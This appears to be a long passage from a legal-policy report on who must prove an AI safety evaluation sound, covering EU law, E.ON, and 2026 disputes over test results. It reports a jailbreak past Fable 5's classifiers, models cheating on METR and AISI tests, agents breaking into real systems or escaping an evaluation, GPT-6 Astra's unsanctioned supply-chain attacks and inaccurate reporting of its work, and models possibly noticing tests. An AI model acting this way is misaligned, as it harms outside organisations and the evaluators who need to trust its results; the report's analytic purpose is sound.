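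Using an outside expert protects secrets, as the arbitration panel's own expert did in the Landis case, but the developer's engineers usually know the model best. An outside expert may not realise that an odd line in a transcript shows the evaluators loading an old version of the model. The file also excludes internal documents of the Commission and the scientific panel. If a member of the scientific panel runs the test, the two sides could dispute whether the working notes are evidence or internal documents.

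Before it opens proceedings for a fine, the Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding of an infringement. That finding could rest largely on a test result that the developer has not yet had a chance to answer.

Another EU law gives the developer some protection. Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), on product safety enforcement, requires authorities to state the exact grounds for a measure and to give the company at least ten working days to respond. In urgent cases they can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Article 94 of the AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, extends these rights to developers of general-purpose models, with any necessary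 changes.

### No rule on who must prove the test sound

Neither the Act's provisions on evaluations and fines nor the Implementing Regulation specifies who must prove that an evaluation was sound. The Regulation comes closest in a clause stating that the limits on file access do not stop the Commission from using information "necessary to prove an infringement". This implies that the Commission must prove the infringement, but leaves open who must prove a fault in the test. The Regulation also gives developers no right to a retest and does not require the Commission to keep the transcripts for any particular period.

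General EU law on fines fills part of the gap. No court had ruled on a disputed evaluation under the AI Act by early October 2026, so what follows is an inference from competition cases.

The most useful case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *E.ON Energie AG v European Commission* (2012). In May 2006, Commission inspectors locked documents in a room at E.ON Energie's Munich offices and secured the door with an adhesive seal that shows the word "VOID" if anyone peels it off. The next morning the inspectors found "VOID" all over the seal, and the Commission later fined the company €38 million.

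E.ON argued, in effect, that this was a false failure, because the seal was past its shelf life and a cleaner might have wiped it with a product that set off the reaction. The company submitted three expert opinions on how such seals behave and sworn statements from 20 people with keys to the room. The Commission hired its own adhesives expert and ran tests with the cleaning product.

The Court began by stating that the Commission must prove the infringement, and that the presumption of innocence gives a company facing a fine the benefit of any doubt. But once the Commission has evidence that is in principle sufficient, a company that challenges it must prove that a problem existed and that the problem undermines the evidence. Pointing out that something might have gone wrong is not enough. E.ON lost because it had not proved both points.

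The Court said more bluntly in a press release, *E.ON Energie AG v Commission* (2012), that the Commission could not use seals at all if companies could discredit them merely by suggesting that they were defective. The same reasoning could apply to AI evaluations, since anyone can suggest that a test had a bug.

Courts would probably treat the AI Act the same way. The Commission again imposes the fine for intentional or negligent conduct, and the presumption of innocence is a general principle of EU law. One reason for doubt is that AI evaluations are newer than seals, which the Commission had used many times and whose manufacturer could explain how they worked. A court might want the Commission to show that an evaluation method works before treating its result as sufficient evidence. The panel in Veerpalu's case required something similar for the growth hormone limits.

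*E.ON* leaves unclear who wins when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a bug invalidated the whole evaluation, and the Commission has no other evidence. The developer has not proved the bug, so it seems to lose. But a court that sees a 50% chance that the only evidence is worthless surely has a doubt, and the company is supposed to get the benefit of any doubt. The Court's wording about proving the problem favours the Commission. If that reading is right, a developer in Europe would be worse off than Allegheny Ludlum, which would have won if the evidence had been evenly balanced.

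An exception applies if the Commission's own conduct prevents the company from proving the problem. E.ON invoked it, arguing that the inspectors had chosen an outdated seal and opened the door before photographing it. The lower court found that the Commission had not caused any real uncertainty. A developer could have a better claim if the Commission made it switch off its logs and then lost the transcripts, because the developer could then hardly show what went wrong in the test. That claim would be much weaker if the Commission had kept complete records and let the developer's outside experts examine them.

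A developer may also do better by accepting the result and disputing what it means. The Court in *E.ON* distinguished cases based on direct evidence from cases in which the Commission infers an infringement only because nothing else seems to explain the facts. In the second kind of case, the company needs only to offer another plausible explanation. Suppose a test shows that a model can write working malware, and the Commission infers that the developer neglected the risk. The developer replies that the evaluators tested the model alone, while customers can only use it with filters that block such requests. If the Commission's case rests only on that inference, the developer's explanation might be enough.

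EU courts also check whether the Commission did its own analysis properly. In 2009 the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion, chiefly over rebates to computer makers. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment of that decision in October 2024, according to its press release, *Commission v Intel Corporation* (2024). The law firm Plesner's *Intel's fine of EUR 1.06 billion overturned* says the Commission lacked the thorough economic analysis needed to apply the "as-efficient competitor" test, which asks whether an equally efficient rival could match a company's conduct. Intel did not have to prove that its rebates were harmless. A developer could likewise win by finding a serious mistake in the Commission's evaluation report, without showing that its model was safe.

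### A presumption based on computing power

The Act does put a burden on developers earlier, when the Commission decides which models count as having systemic risk. In the European Commission's edition, *Article 51* classes a model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and presumes that it has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

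Under *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will. When it does so, it can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated". If the developer does not demonstrate that the model poses no systemic risk, the Commission rejects the arguments and the model keeps its classification.

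The Commission's 2025 guidelines tie this argument to what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge. A developer might support the argument with tests in which its model performs much worse than other large models, so it has a reason to test badly. A low score doesn't show whether the model lacks abilities or the testers didn't try hard to bring them out. Similarly, an erratic laboratory could make toxic wastewater pass the older water-flea test. Putting the burden of proof on the developer helps because the Commission can reject weak tests without running better ones.

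The legislature put a burden of persuasion on developers for the classification, but not for evaluations or fines. This difference supports the view that the Commission must still prove an infringement. The presumption would not help the Commission do so, because a model can pose a systemic risk even if its developer has assessed and reduced that risk as the Act requires.

The different burdens also make sense given the consequences. A developer whose model is wrongly classified as posing systemic risk has to do extra safety work and paperwork, while one that wrongly loses a case over a fine could pay hundreds of millions of euros. The computing threshold is crude but easy to apply, and without a presumption the Commission would have to evaluate every large model to decide which rules applied.

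### One failed evaluation from test to judgment

Suppose the AI Office tests whether a new model can break into computer networks. Its experts build a simulated company network and let the model attack it 200 times. The model breaks in 60 times, a success rate of 30%. The developer had reported a rate of about 5% in its own tests and released the model with few restrictions. The Commission concludes that the developer neglected its duty to assess the risk.

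The developer suspects that the experts left a default password on one of the simulated machines, making the network far too easy to enter. The table shows what each side would have to produce. The last two rows are based on *E.ON*.

| Stage | The Commission | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Request for access | A decision with its legal basis, purpose, reasons and technical terms | Working access to the model by the deadline |
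| Preliminary findings | The findings and every document they mention | Nothing yet |
| Written observations | Access to the file, if the developer asks | Evidence of the password and of its effect |
| Decision to impose a fine | A finding of an infringement, committed intentionally or negligently | Nothing more |
| General Court | Evidence that is in principle sufficient to prove the infringement | Proof that the password existed and undermines that evidence |
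| Court of Justice | An answer to the legal arguments | An error of law by the General Court |

The developer's outside expert finds in the transcripts that the model used the default password in 52 of its 60 successful attacks. That proves the flaw existed, but the model might have found another way in without the password, so the developer needs a second test on a network rebuilt without it. If the model then gets in only 9 times out of 200, the developer has a strong case that the 30% figure is wrong. If the model still gets in 40 times, the password was a real mistake, but correcting it does not clear the developer, because 20% is still four times the rate it had reported.

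The developer can run that second test only if it knows enough about the original network to rebuild it. The Commission's file may contain the network's design, but access may be limited to the outside experts. Those experts would then have to run the test on the developer's model themselves within 21 days, unless the Commission grants an extension.

The two sides could also settle. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requests a measure. If the developer offers to restrict the model's use for hacking, the Commission can make that commitment binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Many developers would probably prefer this to a long dispute, even if they thought the test was wrong, but it would leave open whether the password had mattered.

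If the Commission imposes a fine, the developer can challenge it in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. The developer needs to win the argument about the password there, because an appeal to the Court of Justice covers only points of law. That court will not reconsider how convincing the transcripts were unless the General Court plainly distorted them. In *E.ON*, the Court of Justice refused to reopen the findings about the seal's shelf life for this reason.

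The Act gives the courts *unlimited jurisdiction* over the fine itself, so they can cancel, reduce or increase it. A developer whose argument partly succeeds might therefore get a smaller fine. In this example, a judge who thought the true rate was 20% could decide that the developer had broken its duty, but less seriously than the Commission thought.

Litigation is also very slow for a dispute about an AI model. E.ON waited almost five years after its fine for the final judgment, and Intel waited fifteen. A developer that wins can recover a fine, but not the sales it lost while its model was off the market. It can ask the General Court to suspend a measure in the meantime, but it must then show urgency and a prima facie case. The evidence the developer can gather in the first few weeks could therefore matter more than the burden of proof in a trial years later.

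Delay can hurt the Commission as well. It has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for access, restarts the five-year period, up to ten years in total, not counting time in court. By then the developer may have retired the model, and neither side could run it again unless someone had kept a copy along with the software around it.

### When an injured person sues

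A disputed evaluation could also matter if someone harmed by the AI sues. The EU's Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Article 10 eases that burden with several rebuttable presumptions.

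A court must presume that a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence the court ordered it to produce. It must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use. If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage.

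Another presumption is designed for complicated products. If the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving a defect, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume it. The court can do the same for causation. For example, a hospital patient may be unable to work out why an AI system recommended the wrong dose. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

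Suppose the Commission's evaluators found that the dosing system gave dangerous advice in 8% of test cases, and the developer disputes the figure. The patient could use the result as evidence that a defect is likely. If the court agrees that a defect is likely and finds the case too complex for the patient to prove in full, the developer must prove that the system was not defective. An unresolved dispute about the test could then count against the developer in the patient's case, even though it might have saved the developer from a fine.

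The presumption based on broken safety requirements is less certain to help the patient, because a developer's failure to document or assess a risk under the AI Act does not necessarily mean that its product broke a safety requirement. The patient would have a simpler argument if the system also broke a specific rule for medical devices.

The presumption about disclosure gives the developer a strong reason to keep its test records and hand them over. Veerpalu's laboratory had no such reason to share its quality-control policy. But the presumption does not help with missing Commission transcripts, because the developer never had them to disclose.

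### American state laws

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, relies on developers' own tests. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The state does not test the models, so the law has no procedure for contesting a failed official test.

A dispute over a test could still arise if the state's attorney general used an outside result to argue that a developer had made a materially misleading statement about the risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation and would have to prove the violation, as in other civil cases. The statute exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but does not say who must prove that. Courts often require the party claiming an exemption to prove that it applies. A developer that had kept full records of its own tests could much more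 easily show that it had good reason to believe its statements.

New York's RAISE Act also relies mainly on developers' own safety plans and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. As with SB 53, the first question in a dispute would probably be whether the developer had followed its plan and reported honestly. A model's score on an outside test would be evidence on that question, but not itself a violation.

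Under California's SB 813, as its sponsor proposed it in 2025, private organisations would certify AI models, and a certificate would give the developer some protection if someone later sued over an injury. The developer would have to satisfy the certifier to get that protection, much as a drug maker has to satisfy its own quality unit before it sells a batch. A developer without a certificate would face such a lawsuit under the ordinary rules.

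## AI test results whose meaning was disputed

In June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Commerce Department had the clearest dispute so far between an AI developer and a regulator over a test result. It took place under US export controls rather than a law written for AI. Most of that year's other disputes were among developers and testers. One tester was the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models under voluntary agreements and cannot fine anyone.

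### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work and released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards. These included *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. A *jailbreak* is a technique for getting past such safeguards.

Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The US government learned of their report, and on 12 June it ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and a second model from foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order by letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down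 Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The two sides gave different accounts of the hours before the order. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence, though the company had seen a report it believed was the basis of the order. A company source said a 1 p.m. call had given Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. But an official said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade the company, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario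 Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

Anthropic did not deny that the jailbreak worked, but said that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Sacks replied that neither the government nor the partner that had found the jailbreak agreed that it was not serious. Katie Moussouris, an outside security expert, called the jailbreak simple and said that the researchers had needed a manual process to turn the model's output into scripts, according to Fortune (2026).

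Anthropic also tested other models. Several that were less capable than Fable 5 found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tested on the exploit produced the same demonstration. If weaker models give the same result, the demonstration is hardly any evidence that Fable 5 offers hackers something new.

That does not fully answer the government. The jailbreak got easy tasks past the safeguards, and the same gap might let harder ones through. Anthropic's published comparison covered only the tasks in Amazon's report. On the wider risk, the company pointed to thousands of hours of pre-release testing by its own teams, the US government, AISI and others, none of whom had found a *universal* jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking tasks.

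The dispute ended in an agreement, without a ruling on who was right. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to the Miami Herald, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

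For those 18 days Anthropic in effect had the burden of persuasion, because Fable 5 stayed off until the government was satisfied. An emergency can justify acting first, but by Anthropic's account the letter lacked the exact grounds that EU law would require. A developer needs those grounds to know which tasks to run in comparison tests.

There was also no agreed standard for how severe a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much more it lets a user do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's jailbreak would presumably score low on the first criterion. A regulator should be careful about adopting the scale as it stands, because some of the companies drafting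 it would have their own models judged by it.

A government finding about an OpenAI product had caused no such dispute a year earlier. CAISI found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks online for its user. CAISI at first thought that attackers could not use them, but then combined them with another technique into a complete attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI published the finding in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and did not contest it. A working attack is harder to dispute than a list of minor flaws, and OpenAI was not facing an order to withdraw its product.

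### Whether cheating counts as success

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, summarises a model's ability as a *time horizon*. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model kept cheating. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task did not allow, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) reported that the result depended heavily on how it treated these attempts.

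| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The top of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

The rule for counting cheating can greatly change a model's score. In an invented example, a model attempts eight long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those attempts, and 75% if cheating counts as success. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so a few attempts can also change its estimate substantially.

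Each rule for scoring attempts in which a model cheated can mislead. Counting them as failures, the standard rule, assumes that the model could not have done the work without cheating, which nobody knows. That rule is lenient when a regulator is worried about dangerous abilities, because it may understate what the model can do. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them can make the model look too capable, because it may cheat mostly on the tasks it finds hardest. A regulator worried about whether the model obeys instructions should treat the cheating itself as the finding.

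METR itself raised the problem and considered none of the three figures robust. In a legal dispute, someone would have to choose one. If a law required a special licence for models with a horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the limit under the standard rule and above it under the other two. OpenAI could fairly argue for the standard rule because METR had not picked it to suit this result, whereas WADA had switched curves between studies in Veerpalu's case.

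METR still concluded that the model did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

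Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time in AISI's cybersecurity tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of them, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI staff read the transcripts of its published capability tests, and the institute says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has got away with cheating in the results it reports. That assurance depends on the reviewers' ability to recognise cheating.

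### Coding tasks that reject correct answers

AI tests sometimes mark correct solutions wrong. OpenAI found many tasks with this flaw when it audited two well-known coding tests on which its own models compete.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects. For each problem, the model reads a description of a bug and writes a fix without seeing the tests that will grade it. The fix must pass all the tests. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 earlier problems and removing the faulty ones.

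*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports on a review of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them that the experts who had earlier checked the benchmark had missed. One test, for example, required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned, so it rejected correct fixes that used a different name.

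The audit implies a rough ceiling of 84% on honest scores, which is what a model would get by solving every sound problem and none of the flawed ones, about 82 of the 500. This assumes that the problems OpenAI did not audit are all sound. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left hardly any room to distinguish an excellent model from a very good one.

Some models had probably also been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of them, its written reasoning referred to a detail that the software's developers added in a later version. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google, and all three reproduced original fixes or exact wording for some problems. The benchmark therefore gave credit for some remembered solutions, in addition to marking some correct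 solutions as wrong.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro too, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while engineers in a separate review, five to a task, judged 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

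The scores suggest that broken tasks also produced undeserved passes. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587, but by the lower count only 531 were sound, so at least 56 of its passes must have come from broken tasks. By the engineers' count, at least 105 did. Some of the broken tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The independent testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because it found that some models copied solutions from the projects' own records, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

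OpenAI had an interest in the outcome and ran both audits itself, with engineers it had recruited. But the tasks it audited are public, so others can check them. At least one outside programmer who reviewed all of SWE-Bench Pro also found many unsolvable tasks, though a smaller share than OpenAI estimated. OpenAI also reported contamination in its own models, which makes the audits more credible.

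No regulator was involved, and these tests measure coding ability rather than safety, but OpenAI uses coding results when it decides whether a model is safe to release. The first audit looked only at problems that a model kept failing, so correcting them would mostly raise scores, which suits a company advertising its model's skill. If a high score could keep the model off the market, the same company would have more reason to look for faults in the tasks its model had passed. Pennwalt had the same one-sided interest in its laboratory's errors.

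### Real break-ins during badly run tests

A test can be badly set up and still reveal dangerous behaviour. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its cybersecurity evaluations. A misconfiguration had left another company's testing environment connected to the open internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

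The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach those organisations, but the break-ins still happened. Allegheny Ludlum's reagent could add zinc to a reading, whereas an open internet connection does not put a false break-in on the record. The connection may, however, change what can be inferred about the model from the break-in.

| Claim about the model | Does the open connection undermine it? |
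|---|---|
| It entered a real organisation's systems | No |
| It is able to break into systems like those | No |
| It knew that the target was real and off limits | Possibly, if its instructions suggested that everything it could reach was part of the exercise |
| The product on sale would do the same for a customer | Largely, because customers use it under different conditions |

A developer that contests such a result should therefore say which claim it disputes. The misconfiguration is no defence if the regulator has to prove only that the model can break into a company, but it could be a good defence if the regulator has to prove that the model deliberately ignored its instructions.

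AISI had a similar incident, although it had connected its models to the internet on purpose. It wanted to test them under the conditions a human attacker would have, so it had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI says its security monitoring detected data leaving a testing system on 28 July and staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. In ten of the test's 122 runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

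In its reply, OpenAI pointed out that only two of the 19 actions involved its model. It also described AISI's instructions, which told the agents to act as cybersecurity experts, named the simulated networks they could attack and listed several systems as out of bounds. But AISI had also given the agents live internet access. OpenAI called the simulated network AISI's "intended" boundary, which leaves open how clear that boundary was to the agents.

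The programmer Simon Willison wrote that the attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" to him, given that the agents had internet access and the classifiers were off. This is a fair criticism of the precautions but a weaker objection to the finding, because the agents in the other 112 runs took no such action. The conditions allowed the behaviour but did not make it inevitable. AISI asked people to interpret the incident with caution because the public cannot buy the models in the form it tested.

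AISI had the transcripts and investigated its own test. It described changes to its security on 1 October, and on 23 October it published an inquiry into why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack. An institute investigating its own test has some reason to blame the model, and the developer has some reason to blame the instructions. An outsider with the full transcripts could judge between these explanations.

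An outside investigator may have much less evidence to start with. Also in July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a breach by autonomous agents, and OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had broken out of one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations. According to Axios, Hugging Face analysed the attack with an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai because the safeguards on leading American models had hindered the analysis. Traces on a victim's servers can show what the intruders did there, but an investigator normally needs the developer's records to find out what the agents' instructions were or whether they understood that the target was real.

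In December 2026, a set-up error changed what a test result meant, though it harmed no one outside the test. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed. But a misconfiguration let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

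AISI meant to test an attack from outside the network, but the test was closer to an attack by someone already inside without a password. Mathur quotes the institute's acknowledgment of this in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The results therefore show that the two models can take over the simulated network once inside, but not that they can get in from outside. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, presumably from the same starting position, so the mistake had not made the test trivial. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

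### A model tested without its safeguards

The September 2026 result for GPT-6 Astra raised a different difficulty, because AISI had chosen the test conditions deliberately and they differed from those of the product on sale. AISI tested the model in simulations before its release, with the cyber classifiers switched off, and looked for unsanctioned *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install.

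GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did, but AISI had tested it on a smaller set, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

A defender of the model could object that its permission was ambiguous. Astra often asked before attacking and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval, though it sometimes noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The ambiguity may explain some of the 29.2%, but not the attacks Astra still occasionally completed after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

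According to AISI, the main limitation was that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation, which could bias the result either way. A model may attack if it believes nobody can get hurt, or behave better than usual if it suspects a test. From the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI concluded only that the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

OpenAI, however, said in its safety report for Astra that the model was better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Socket, which sells software security, accepted that Astra had behaved better in those settings but said this did not establish that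 it would respect its limits everywhere.

The two results are compatible. OpenAI used ordinary work, whereas AISI built situations in which an attack was a realistic possibility, partly by drawing on earlier incidents. If ten in every million tasks were like AISI's and the rest were like OpenAI's, then at the measured rates Astra would receive about 630 flags and complete about three supply-chain attacks per million tasks, while Sol would receive about 1,350 flags and complete fewer than one attack. A customer could therefore be right that Astra behaves better overall, even if a regulator correctly found it more likely to do something serious. If OpenAI ever had to answer AISI's result before a regulator, a low average from ordinary tasks would not rebut it.

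The 29.2% rate also does not apply to the public product, because OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. If the safeguards missed one such attack in 100, the rate in the same situations would be about 0.3%. AISI did not measure how many attacks the safeguards miss, and it warned that sandboxing (confining a model to a closed environment) and monitoring could become less reliable as models improve. The test is more informative about what happens when the safeguards fail or when someone with access turns them off.

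After the December result, OpenAI replied that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra had stricter limits and that users needed separate verification for its cybersecurity functions, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, a Ukrainian report based on The Guardian's. The reply did not dispute the model's ability. AISI thought its results, if anything, understated the models' capabilities, and described them as a minimum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

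OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found that the model had trouble staying in scope and telling users accurately what work it had done. The company did not wait for proof that the model would cause harm, much as a drug maker holds back a batch when it cannot explain a failed test.

Testing only the public product may not show what the underlying model can do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers who tried to evaluate Fable 5 before Anthropic withdrew it found that it refused some prompts and passed others to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. On one coding test, ProgramBench, this happened every time. A low score would have accurately reflected what the public was getting, but it would have provided almost no information about what Fable 5 could do if someone got past the safeguards.

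## How the burden could be divided for AI safety evaluations

Anthropic and the US government argued over Fable 5 with no rule on which of them had to prove its point. A law could require developers to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, or require the government to prove that a model is dangerous before stopping it. It could also leave a model unrestricted until it fails a test, then presume that the failure is real unless the developer shows otherwise.

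### Who should have to persuade whom

People who want developers to prove safety usually argue that developers have better access to the evidence. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites Judge Weeramantry's dissent in the 1995 International Court of Justice case that New Zealand brought over French nuclear tests. He thought it logical to reverse the burden of proof when damage might be irreversible, because the party causing the threat may hold most of the information about it. The paper applies the same reasoning to AI developers, who it says "should fully understand" the threat before they sell a product.

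*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that developers do not know what their systems can do until they test them, and sometimes not even then. A developer's access to its model is a good reason to give the developer the burden of production, but a weaker reason to give it the burden of persuasion on a question that nobody can answer yet.

Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reach a similar rule for a different reason. A test that finds no danger is reassuring only if the testers thought of every relevant threat, chose tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, and got the model's best performance. They want developers to publish and justify these assumptions, and development to stop if outside experts find the justification inadequate.

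Governments would still have to understand the models under such a rule. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which supports an "affirmative safety" regime of this kind, says that states would have to build the capacity to check developers' claims. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) reviews several proposals to put the burden on developers and works out mathematically when they can succeed. It finds that for some regulations, no mechanism can fully achieve the intended result.

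A bill that Anthropic drafted and showed to members of Congress in October 2026 comes much closer to making the government prove danger. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Even if the Commerce Department found such a risk, it would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model, as Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* explains. As the party asking for the order, the department would normally have to persuade the judge.

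Anthropic has an obvious interest in this rule after losing Fable 5 for 18 days. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described something stricter. He wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of models that "do not meet high standards of safety", as Turan (2026), in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*, reported. A model could fall short of a high standard without posing an imminent billion-dollar risk. Anthropic says the bill follows the policy framework it published that month. A competing House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give the government authority to halt dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

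A government that must prove danger needs evidence, and the developer has most of it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) therefore proposes 15 regulatory objectives intended to produce evidence, through measures such as risk assessments and documentation. The paper accepts that this information could lead to stricter rules later, but argues that people would still have to review the evidence and decide on those rules. Anthropic's bill would impose some duties of this kind by requiring developers to test their models and submit to independent evaluation.

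A presumption after a failed test seems to have fewer advocates in AI policy, although the Clean Air Act already uses one for the days after a failed smokestack test. The closest argument is in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which treats an AI audit as a choice between null hypotheses, like the two versions of the water-flea test. The developer has no reason to volunteer evidence if the auditor presumes compliance, but wants to provide enough to change the auditor's mind if the auditor presumes non-compliance. A presumption that begins with a documented failure would create that incentive only after the failure. Before then, the developer would have a reason to avoid difficult tests, so the law would also have to guarantee evaluators access.

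### Safe enough rather than certainly safe

The usual objection to making developers prove safety is that nobody can, so the rule amounts to a ban. This is at least partly right for Barnett and Thiergart's version. They think developers might be able to justify their assumptions about human misuse, because experts can work out what malicious people would try. They see no clear way to justify the same assumptions about an AI acting on its own, because it might find a way to cause harm that no human had considered. They would still halt high-risk development unless the assumptions held with "very high probability", so a government that adopted their rule should expect it to stop some projects.

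Supporters of *safety cases* reply that the developer does not have to prove that harm is impossible. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) quotes a definition in which the developer shows that its product stays below "maximum risk thresholds set by the regulator". The EPA's 25% tolerance in the newer water-flea test served the same purpose as these thresholds.

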